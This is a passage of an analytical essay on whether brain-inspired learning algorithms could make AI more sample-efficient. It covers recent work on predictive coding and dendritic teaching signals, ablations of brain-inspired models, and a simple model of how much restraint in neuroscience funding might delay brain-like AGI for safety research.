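Target propagation gives each layer a target, the activity it should have produced, instead of an error gradient (*NeuroPlastic*, 2026). It usually gets the targets by learning to run the network approximately in reverse, from the right answer back to the activity that would have produced it. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* proposes a version for networks with realistic cell types, in which a neuron finds its error by comparing excitation from higher areas with inhibition from its neighbours.

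For years these rules did well only on small problems, but they are now catching up. *A Study of Hidden-State Optimization Order in Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) removed a nine-point deficit in a simple network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, by changing the order in which the layers settle. *Scaling Equilibrium Propagation to Deeper Neural Network Architectures* (Sankar Vinayak E P, 2025) almost doubled the depth that equilibrium propagation could handle by adding connections that skip layers. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, 2026) combined predictive coding and equilibrium propagation on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, and counted an answer as correct if the right label was among five guesses.

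| Rule | Test | Correct | Correct with backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard predictive coding | CIFAR-10, simple network | 41.7% | 51.0% |
| Predictive coding, new settling order | CIFAR-10, simple network | 51.4% | 51.0% |
| Equilibrium propagation | CIFAR-10, 13 layers | 93.9% | About the same |
| Predictive coding network, equilibrium propagation | ImageNet, 10 layers | 86.8% | 87.8% |

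In 2018 Sergey Bartunov and colleagues found that target propagation did far worse than backpropagation on ImageNet. A 2022 version came close to backpropagation on downsized ImageNet images, but its designers had trained it so that its targets would agree with backpropagation.

Predictive coding is still difficult to scale to deep networks and large datasets. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) found that standard predictive coding performs much worse as networks get deeper, though a combination of fixes let a 10-layer network match backpropagation. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) trained networks with more than 100 layers, but only on simple tasks, and it describes large datasets as the main challenge. Language models, which are trained on trillions of tokens, would be harder still.

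These comparisons hardly bear on sample efficiency. They test whether a rule can do as well as backpropagation from the same training data, and a rule that exactly matched backpropagation would be no closer to human sample efficiency. Much of the interest in these rules comes from people who want to build low-power chips. The best evidence that such a rule could save data is from Yuhang Song and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that networks that let their activity settle before changing their weights learn faster than with backpropagation when examples come one at a time or are scarce, and that new learning interferes less with old. Their networks and tasks were small. If the effect grew with scale, it would be very important, but the newer and larger tests were not designed to measure it.

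### A test in living mice

Testing a candidate learning rule in an animal is hard because nobody knows how a given neuron's activity should change to improve the animal's performance. Valerio Francioni, a neuroscientist who worked on the problem at MIT, uses the example of someone learning the piano. A recording would show that the person's brain was changing, but not which neurons should become more active to make the playing better.

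Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, solved this by choosing how each neuron would affect the task. They selected eight to ten neurons in a mouse's cortex and used their activity to rotate a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group turned the pattern toward an angle that earned a reward, and activity in the second group turned it away. All six mice learned the task, mostly by reducing activity in the second group.

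The researchers compared activity in each neuron's cell body with activity in its distant dendrites, the branches where theorists expected teaching signals to arrive. The dendrites of the helpful neurons were relatively more active while the error was shrinking, and those of the unhelpful neurons while it was growing. If the brain had only broadcast a signal that things were going well, both groups should have reacted alike. When the researchers used light to activate cells that inhibit the dendrites, the dendritic signals disappeared and learning failed. When MIT announced the journal version in March 2026, Mark Harnett, the head of the laboratory, said that broadcast signals such as dopamine work but are inefficient because every neuron gets the same message.

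The experiment is the best evidence so far that brain data can distinguish between learning rules. It is strong evidence against a rule that uses only broadcast signals, at least in this part of the cortex. It also fits Gershman's argument, since theorists had told the researchers where to look. But the recordings added something to the classical theory, because the signals followed how fast the error was changing rather than the error itself, which is what classical backpropagation uses.

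These results are still far from identifying an algorithm. The signals were weak, and a decoder using them correctly predicted whether a trial would succeed in only 57% of cases, against 50% by chance. Francioni and colleagues don't know where the signals come from, or whether they change synapses or only affect the neurons' activity at the time. The chosen neurons also controlled the screen directly, so the experiment didn't test credit assignment where it is hardest, in neurons many steps away from any action. If further work showed that the cortex runs something close to backpropagation, it would confirm a method engineers have used since the 1980s.

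### Marblestone's reward-function hypothesis

Adam Marblestone thinks neuroscientists should study the brain's training signals to find what AI lacks. In an essay for the magazine Asterisk, he says that engineers have largely mastered the design of networks and the rules for changing them, but that the training signal has been neglected. He suspects that evolution gave the brain a large set of specific rewards and other teaching signals, which lead an animal to learn what it needs within one lifetime. He builds on Byrnes's division of the brain into a part that learns, including the cortex, and a mostly innate part that steers the learning, including the hypothalamus and brainstem.

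A 2012 model by Shimon Ullman and colleagues, which Marblestone cites, illustrates how a crude signal could save a lot of data. It assumes that babies have an innate detector for one thing making another move. Whatever does the moving is often a hand, so the detector can label hands for the rest of the brain without anyone telling the baby what a hand is. People usually look at what their hands are doing, so a baby who can find hands and faces can learn to tell where someone is looking, which helps with learning from other people.

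Some of Marblestone's evidence comes from songbirds. A young bird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it, and its dopamine neurons respond to whether each note came out closer to the memory or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these error signals. This is good evidence that a brain can compute a complex reward from its own memories and switch it off when practice is over. But the bird still practises its song thousands of times, so it is a poor model of learning from a few examples.

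Marblestone also points to fruit flies, which have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron signalling to different compartments of the brain's centre for learning associations. In mice, a 2023 study found that a disproportionate share of the brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. He reads this as a sign that evolution put much of its detailed design into the steering part of the brain. That seems fair, though these regions also control body temperature, hunger, breathing and hormones, and many of the cell types may have nothing to do with teaching the cortex. He says the theory is far from validated, and that testing it would probably take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

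Engineers have tried one reward of this sort, curiosity. In the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to do many things right before scoring, and DeepMind's well-known Atari network scored zero. In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues at OpenAI rewarded a program for reaching screens it found hard to predict. Its average score passed the human average, but this took nearly 2 billion frames, or about a year of continuous play. Adrien Ali Taïga and colleagues later compared several exploration bonuses across many Atari games. The bonuses helped in *Montezuma's Revenge* but gave no meaningful advantage over occasional random moves in the other games that are hard to explore, and they often did worse in easy ones. The agent that needed 4 million actions in Dubey and colleagues' platform game also had a curiosity reward.

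So curiosity can help a program learn a game it otherwise couldn't, but on this evidence it doesn't make the program learn like a person. The engineers' version of curiosity is also very simple. It treats all novelty alike, whereas a baby seems to care much more about faces, voices and things it can move. A richer set of rewards might do better, but few people have tried to build one.

Byrnes, whose work Marblestone draws on, doubts that rewards are the main reason people learn so efficiently. In what appears to be his reply to a reader of *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, he says that the human brain has many innovations outside the cortex, particularly for social instincts. He doesn't think engineers need to understand these innovations to build AGI, though he says understanding them would be very helpful for making AGI safe. He grants that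 the cortex needs some guidance, such as a signal that speech is worth attending to.

Byrnes's argument is stronger for skills that evolution could not have anticipated. No innate reward is specific to card games or calculus, yet people who want to learn them need far fewer examples than a neural network does. Rewards may matter more in infancy, when they influence what a baby looks at and tries out, and therefore the prior the child brings to later learning. In that case, Marblestone's hypothesis would explain part of the human advantage without any new learning algorithm. Connectomes would also be more useful for studying these rewards than they are for studying the cortex. Byrnes expects them to help greatly with the hypothalamus and brainstem, whose circuits are innate and specialized.

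### What the brain-inspired parts contribute

Several companies and research groups have built learning systems based on theories of the brain. These systems also contain plenty of ordinary engineering, so a good score doesn't show that the theory was right. A better test is to remove the brain-inspired part, or replace it with a standard component, and see how much performance falls.

Others have run this test on the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which Sapient Intelligence released in 2025. The model has two recurrent modules, one slow and one fast, modelled on how areas of the cortex work at different speeds. With only 27 million weights and about 1,000 training examples, it reportedly solved 40% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, an earlier benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation in which a solver has to infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Sapient also reported that activity was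 more varied in the slow module than in the fast one, much as it is more varied in higher areas of the mouse cortex than in lower ones.

The foundation measured the model's score on its private puzzles at 32%, which was still impressive for such a small model. It then replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of about the same size, and the score came within about 5 percentage points of the original. The score depended much more on an outer loop in which the model repeatedly revises its answer. Adding a single round of revision raised the score by 13 points. The model had also trained on the example grids from the puzzles it would have to solve. When the foundation left out the other training puzzles, the model still scored 31% on the public set, down from 41%, so it had learned rather little that carried over from one puzzle to another.

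A few months later Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, simplified the design by dropping the two modules and the biological argument for them. Her Tiny Recursive Model uses one two-layer network to revise both its answer and its working notes.

| | Hierarchical Reasoning Model | Tiny Recursive Model |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 27 million | 7 million |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40% | 45% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (a harder version) | 5% | 8% |
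| Very hard Sudoku puzzles | 55% | 87% |

The theory of the brain may have led Sapient's engineers to the good idea of building a model that revises its answers. But they could have left out the part that resembled the cortex, and the model's resemblance to mouse recordings did not show what made it work.

AXIOM, a game-playing program that the company Verses presented in 2025, is based on active inference, the neuroscientist Karl Friston's theory that brains choose actions they expect to bring about preferred outcomes and reduce uncertainty. AXIOM assumes that the screen contains objects that move in simple ways and mostly affect each other when they touch. It adds pieces to its model of the game as it plays and never uses backpropagation. It learned each of ten simple games within 10,000 steps and did better than DreamerV3 and BBF on most of them.

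AXIOM does learn from few samples, and it uses little computation. But Verses designed the games, which consist of plain coloured shapes, and AXIOM started with the assumption that the screen contained objects, while the two rival programs had to discover this. Tsividis and colleagues' agent got a similar advantage from similar assumptions without any theory of the brain. AXIOM's speed therefore most likely comes from its prior about objects, which psychologists had found by watching what surprises babies.

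## How much delay restraint in neuroscience funding could buy

### Byrnes's case for delay

Byrnes wants neuroscientists to work out the cortex's learning algorithm as late as possible, so that safety researchers have more time before it happens. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 15. Conclusion* (revised January 2026), he rates research programmes on a scale of up to five stars and gives minus five to unravelling the details of the brain's learning algorithms.

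He cares most about the order of discoveries. If engineers get the learning algorithm first, they may want to give a machine something like compassion but not know how, because nobody will have worked out how the brain produces it. If neuroscientists first explain the innate circuits behind human social instincts, which he places mostly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, engineers will at least have an example to study. He gives research on those circuits five stars.

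Neuroscience seems to him to be proceeding in the opposite order. He says researchers have written many thousands of papers on how the brain learns from reward, and practically none directly on how it computes the reward. This is unsurprising, because researchers can study learning in rats using something the rats like, such as cheese, and something they dislike, such as an electric shock, without knowing why rats like cheese.

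In 2023 Byrnes considered whether a delay could backfire. In the meantime, rivalry between countries might get worse, somebody might engineer a terrible pandemic, or a different kind of AGI might arrive first. He thought none of these possibilities was a strong reason for or against delay, at least compared with the benefit of more time for safety research.

Byrnes supports connectomics because he thinks better wiring maps would speed up the discovery of the cortex's algorithm only slightly and would help much more with understanding the hypothalamus and brainstem. The maps would also make it more plausible that people could simulate a particular human brain at about the time that other kinds of AGI arrive, which he thinks has some safety advantages. So Byrnes is arguing for a change in what neuroscientists study, and a funder who cut the whole field would also cut the research he most wants.

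### A model with two arrival rates

A simple model shows what a cut might achieve. Let n be the rate at which neuroscience would produce the algorithm, in expected discoveries per year, and let m be the same for machine learning. If the rates are constant and neither field affects the other, the chance that both have failed to find it after t years is

e^(−nt) × e^(−mt) = e^(−(n+m)t)

and the expected wait is 1/(n + m). Suppose the rates add up to 0.1, so that the expected wait is ten years. If neuroscience supplies a share s of the total and a funder cuts its rate by a fraction c, the added delay is

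10 × cs/(1 − cs)

For example, if neuroscience supplies half of the total and a funder halves its rate, then cs is 0.25 and the delay is 2.5/0.75, or 3.3 years.

| Share of the total rate that depends on neuroscience | Cut | New wait (years) | Delay (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 10.5 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 50% | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| 90% | 50% | 18.2 | 8.2 |
| 10% directly, plus a third of machine learning's rate | 50% | 12.5 | 2.5 |
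| 10% directly, plus a third of machine learning's rate | 25% | 11.1 | 1.1 |

All of these inputs are illustrative, including the ten-year wait. If the wait were five years, every delay in the table would be half as long.

The last two rows drop the assumption that the fields are independent. An engineer with two half-working designs might choose between them by checking which is closer to what the brain does. If a third of machine learning's 90% relies on new neuroscience in this way, that is another 30% of the total, so a cut would affect 40% of the rate instead of 10%. Halving neuroscience would then cause a delay about five times as long. The history of past algorithms gave a rough estimate of 11% for copying the brain, which is close to the first row, but it also contained several cases of inspiration. The delay therefore depends more on how much engineers would miss new hints from neuroscience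 than on whether they would copy a measured rule.

Even with an average delay of 2.5 years, the funder has probably not changed whether somebody finds the algorithm within five years, since the chance of that falls only from 39% to 33%. If the cut ends after five years and neuroscience returns to its full rate, the average delay is only about 0.8 years.

### What the model leaves out

The most serious omission is other routes to powerful AI. The leading developers are trying to reach AGI with language models and their successors, and if they succeed, delaying a more sample-efficient algorithm may not give safety researchers much extra time. Suppose the expected wait for these other routes is also ten years. The expected wait for whichever comes first is then five years, and the cut that added 2.5 years would add less than seven months.

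The model also treats progress as proportional to funding. But funders who have to make cuts usually try to drop the least promising projects first, so halving a budget might reduce n by much less than half. It could also reduce n by more than half if the cut broke up an experienced team or left an expensive microscope without staff.

Funding restraint could also speed up machine learning, because a computational neuroscientist who loses a grant might take a job at an AI company and work on learning algorithms there. In the first row of the table, a rise of less than 6% in machine learning's rate would cancel the whole delay.

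Finally, both rates will probably change. Machine learning could run out of ideas that work, or neuroscientists could develop a way to watch many synapses change while an animal learns. A funder would want to know the rates ten years from now, but even the current rates are guesses.

### Public money

The best-known public programme funding tools to study the brain is the BRAIN Initiative, run by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The initiative's *Understanding the BRAIN Initiative Budget* puts its funding at $680 million in fiscal year 2023, $402 million in 2024 and $321 million in 2025. Funding rose to $429 million for 2026, according to The Transmitter's *Neuroscience, BRAIN Initiative gain budget in ‘bad’ NIH funding bill*.

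That recovery came mostly from the 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 law that gave the programme extra money on a fixed ten-year schedule, which has now ended. The Transmitter's *Letter asks Congress for nearly $500 million to sustain BRAIN Initiative* reports that this will remove $195 million from the 2027 budget, and that 150 organisations asked Congress for $468 million to make up for it. A summary of the House's 2027 spending bill by House Appropriations Committee Democrats lists no direct Cures Act funding. In late November 2026 the two parties were still deadlocked over the budget, with temporary funding due to run out on December 11, according to *The Topline* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe. If Congress only keeps the programme's ordinary funding at its 2026 level, the programme will have about $234 million, roughly a third of what it had in 2023.

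The United States cut this budget by more than half between 2023 and 2025, for reasons other than concern about AI. It is hard to tell whether the cuts delayed anything relevant to learning algorithms, because projects take years and grants awarded earlier were still paying for some of the work.

The BRAIN Initiative is also a poor target for someone with Byrnes's concerns. Its priorities include an atlas of cell types, maps of connections, tools for reaching particular kinds of cells, and better measurements of behaviour. Byrnes supports at least the maps.

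The experiments most likely to reveal a learning rule may be much smaller. Francioni and colleagues' test of teaching signals in the cortex, for example, used six mice. A funder could find hundreds of small projects on the cortex in any large research budget, but would have to guess which might help an AI engineer.

Funders would have to search large budgets for the research to restrain. NIH's 2026 funding included $2.8 billion for its institute for neurological disorders and stroke and $2.2 billion for its institute for mental health, according to COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026). These figures overlap with the BRAIN Initiative's budget, because the initiative gets its ordinary funding through ten institutes, including these two. Much of this money is for understanding and treating disease, so broad cuts would set back that work and be unpopular. The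 president asked Congress to cut NIH by more than 10% for 2027, but the House committee proposed an increase of $100 million. The Society for Neuroscience's *Congress Passes FY26 LHHS Appropriations Bill* (2026) describes the previous year's $415 million increase as part of a bipartisan commitment to research.

### Private money

Private funders can be much more focused on AI. The Astera Institute, a nonprofit co-founded by the technology entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, has committed more than $600 million over a decade to neuroscience under Doris Tsao, who is known for her work on how the brain recognises faces (Astera, 2025). It has also announced more than $1 billion over a decade for brain-inspired AGI (McCaleb, 2026). Dileep George, who leads the AGI effort, came from Google DeepMind, where he worked on agents with memory and planning.

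Together the two programmes average at least $160 million a year. That is more than a third of the BRAIN Initiative's 2026 budget, and about two-thirds of what the initiative would have left if Congress doesn't replace the Cures Act money. Flourish's reported $500 million is additional. Restraint by public funders would not directly affect any of this funding, and might make hiring easier for private groups.

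Some private neuroscience funding is less relevant. The Allen Institute's new programme has $400 million in commitments over 14 years, but *Allen Institute Launches $400M Brain Health Accelerator* (Rice, 2026) describes the programme's first targets as diseases such as Alzheimer's and Parkinson's.

The AI companies spend far more. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to the stock-market filing described in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went on training, research and the company's own use of its models. At that pace, Anthropic spends as much as the BRAIN Initiative's 2026 budget in about two weeks.

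| Programme | Stated amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| NIH BRAIN Initiative, fiscal 2026 | $429 million | $429 million |
| Astera, brain-inspired AGI | Over $1 billion in ten years | Over $100 million |
| Astera, neuroscience | Over $600 million in ten years | Over $60 million |
| Allen Institute, brain health | $400 million in 14 years | About $29 million |
| Anthropic, computing for training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion in six months | About $12 billion |

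The table suggests that a public funder can influence only a small part of the money behind m. Its influence over n is greater but far from complete. Arrival rates can't be inferred from the table, because most of Anthropic's money presumably goes to bigger or better versions of existing methods, while a new learning rule could begin with one person and a toy model.

A single project can also depend on several funders. According to The Transmitter's *Solving intelligence requires new research and funding models*, the map of the adult fruit fly's brain depended on three. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private body, imaged the brain, a US intelligence research agency supported the development of mapping tools, and the BRAIN Initiative paid for data analysis. The article argues that the map almost didn't happen because no single funder had planned the whole project. If so, one funder's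 withdrawal could stop a large project that it only partly funds. But the map was still made, which suggests that scientists with a good project can put together support from unlikely places.

### What engineers can already read

Withholding funding would not remove research that is already published. If Byrnes is right about how much engineers could look up in existing papers, neuroscience could contribute a lot to the algorithm even if all new brain research stopped now.

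This affects c, the size of the cut. Suppose a group of public funders pays for half of the relevant new research and halves its spending. That removes at most a quarter of the new research, the same cut as in the last row of the earlier table, which gave a delay of 1.1 years. If half of neuroscience's future contribution will come from papers that already exist, the cut is only 12.5% and the delay falls to about six months. That estimate already assumes that a third of machine learning's rate depends on neuroscience.

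But old papers may not help much with the hardest part. An engineer who doesn't know which of the conflicting theories of the cortex to believe may need a new experiment to rule some of them out. Restraint in funding would cause more delay if the missing information had to come from new experiments.

New results also reach engineers quickly. Astera promises to share its data, code and methods as they come, and says it would be delighted for others to build on its ideas. Once a result is public, any AI company can use it, whatever the funder intended. Funding the research but delaying publication might gain some time and harm science less than withholding the funding. But the staff would still know the results, and other scientists couldn't check them.

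### Whether automated research favours machine learning

AI systems now do part of the work of AI research. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, although it used its own models for the ratings. OpenAI said the same month that it had built an automated research intern that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

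The companies intend to go much further. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing as putting "closing the loop", in which AI improves AI, at the core of Anthropic's business plan. By his account, the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. Companies write prospectuses to attract investors, so the filing is better evidence of where the money will go than of how soon the plan will work.

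Automation will probably speed up machine learning more than neuroscience, because mice will take just as long to grow however good the software gets. To illustrate with invented durations, suppose a brain experiment takes twelve months, ten of which are spent preparing the animals, training them and making recordings. If AI does the other two months' work ten times faster, the experiment still takes 10.2 months, so a laboratory can run about 18% more experiments a year. Suppose a machine-learning experiment takes two weeks of programming and analysis and two weeks of computer time. Doing the programming and analysis ten times faster cuts the total from 4 weeks to 2.2, so a team can run about 80% more experiments a year.

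A shortage of chips could also slow machine learning research, since a thousand automated researchers may have to wait for the same ones. Anthropic says it has "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment", according to Tom's Hardware. A chip shortage would limit tests on large language models more than work on small ones, and Byrnes expects the important discoveries to begin with toy models. Automated researchers might also program faster without having better ideas, and if they mostly improve language models, they might do little for sample efficiency.

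Automation would give neuroscience some help too. Wiring maps would be much cheaper if people no longer had to correct them by hand. In 2023 an engineer who worked on the fruit fly map thought a whole mouse brain could be mapped in roughly a decade, but called that somewhat optimistic. Automation might shorten that time. It might also let engineers search the existing neuroscience literature far more thoroughly, which would increase the brain's influence on AI without giving funders any more control over that influence.

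To see how this would affect restraint, suppose automation doubles the part of machine learning's rate that does not rely on neuroscience, and leaves everything else alone. The delays in this table come from halving neuroscience's rate:

| Share that depended on neuroscience at first | Wait after automation (years) | Delay before automation (years) | Delay after automation (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
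| 10% | 5.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 6.7 | 3.3 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 9.1 | 8.2 | 6.3 |
| 10% directly, plus a third of machine learning's rate | 6.3 | 2.5 | 0.9 |

In the first and last rows, automation shortens the wait by several years, far more than the cut in neuroscience lengthens it. Restraint still causes a large delay only if neuroscience was by far the most likely source to begin with.

### Whether the delay would be worth its cost

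Restraint looks most valuable if neuroscience has to come first. In the model, the two fields race, so machine learning can succeed while neuroscience is stuck. But suppose engineers cannot make progress until neuroscientists discover how the cortex assigns credit, which takes four years, and then need six more years to turn the discovery into a working system. Halving the speed of neuroscience would then delay the algorithm by four years, and better engineering could not recover that time until the discovery was made. This sequence is more realistic than the race if machine learning lacks something basic that can only be learned from the brain.

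Time before the discovery would also be unusually valuable if Byrnes is right that superintelligence could follow the first impressive results after 30 person-years of research or less. A large company could do that much work in weeks. Safety researchers would then have little chance to study the new system before it became dangerous, so even six extra months before the discovery could help.

A funder who accepts this could refuse to pay for projects meant to extract a learning algorithm from the cortex and spend the money on the hypothalamus or on medical research, without cutting neuroscience in general. Persuading a few private donors might achieve more. McCaleb has committed money to brain-inspired AGI, which Byrnes wants to postpone, and McCaleb alone could presumably redirect much of that money. He would object that brain-inspired research will make AGI safer. That is possible, but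 Byrnes worries that people will learn how to build such a system before they know what goals to give it.

One argument against restraint is that, on moderate assumptions, it would cause only a short delay. In the model, a funding cut that removes an eighth of neuroscience's contribution causes a delay of about six months, even when 40% of the total rate depends on neuroscience. Automation and other routes to AGI would shorten this further. Restraint would also certainly harm people by slowing progress on brain disease, and would perhaps reduce knowledge of the circuits that might help to make AGI safe.

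The value of a delay also depends on how people use it. Byrnes cites an estimate of about $150 million a year for worldwide spending on AGI safety, and guesses that well under 1% of it goes to technical alignment research unrelated to language models. That is less than $1.5 million a year. At that rate, a delay of 2.5 years would allow for less than $4 million of the research he thinks brain-like AGI needs. A donor could fund that much research with a single grant, without slowing anyone else's work.

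Money can't fully replace time, because new researchers need training and some ideas depend on earlier ones. But in a field this small, more funding would probably help sooner than a cut to neuroscience would. The same donor could pay neuroscientists to study social instincts, which would bring forward the knowledge Byrnes wants first. That would be useful even if machine learning found the algorithm without help from neuroscience.
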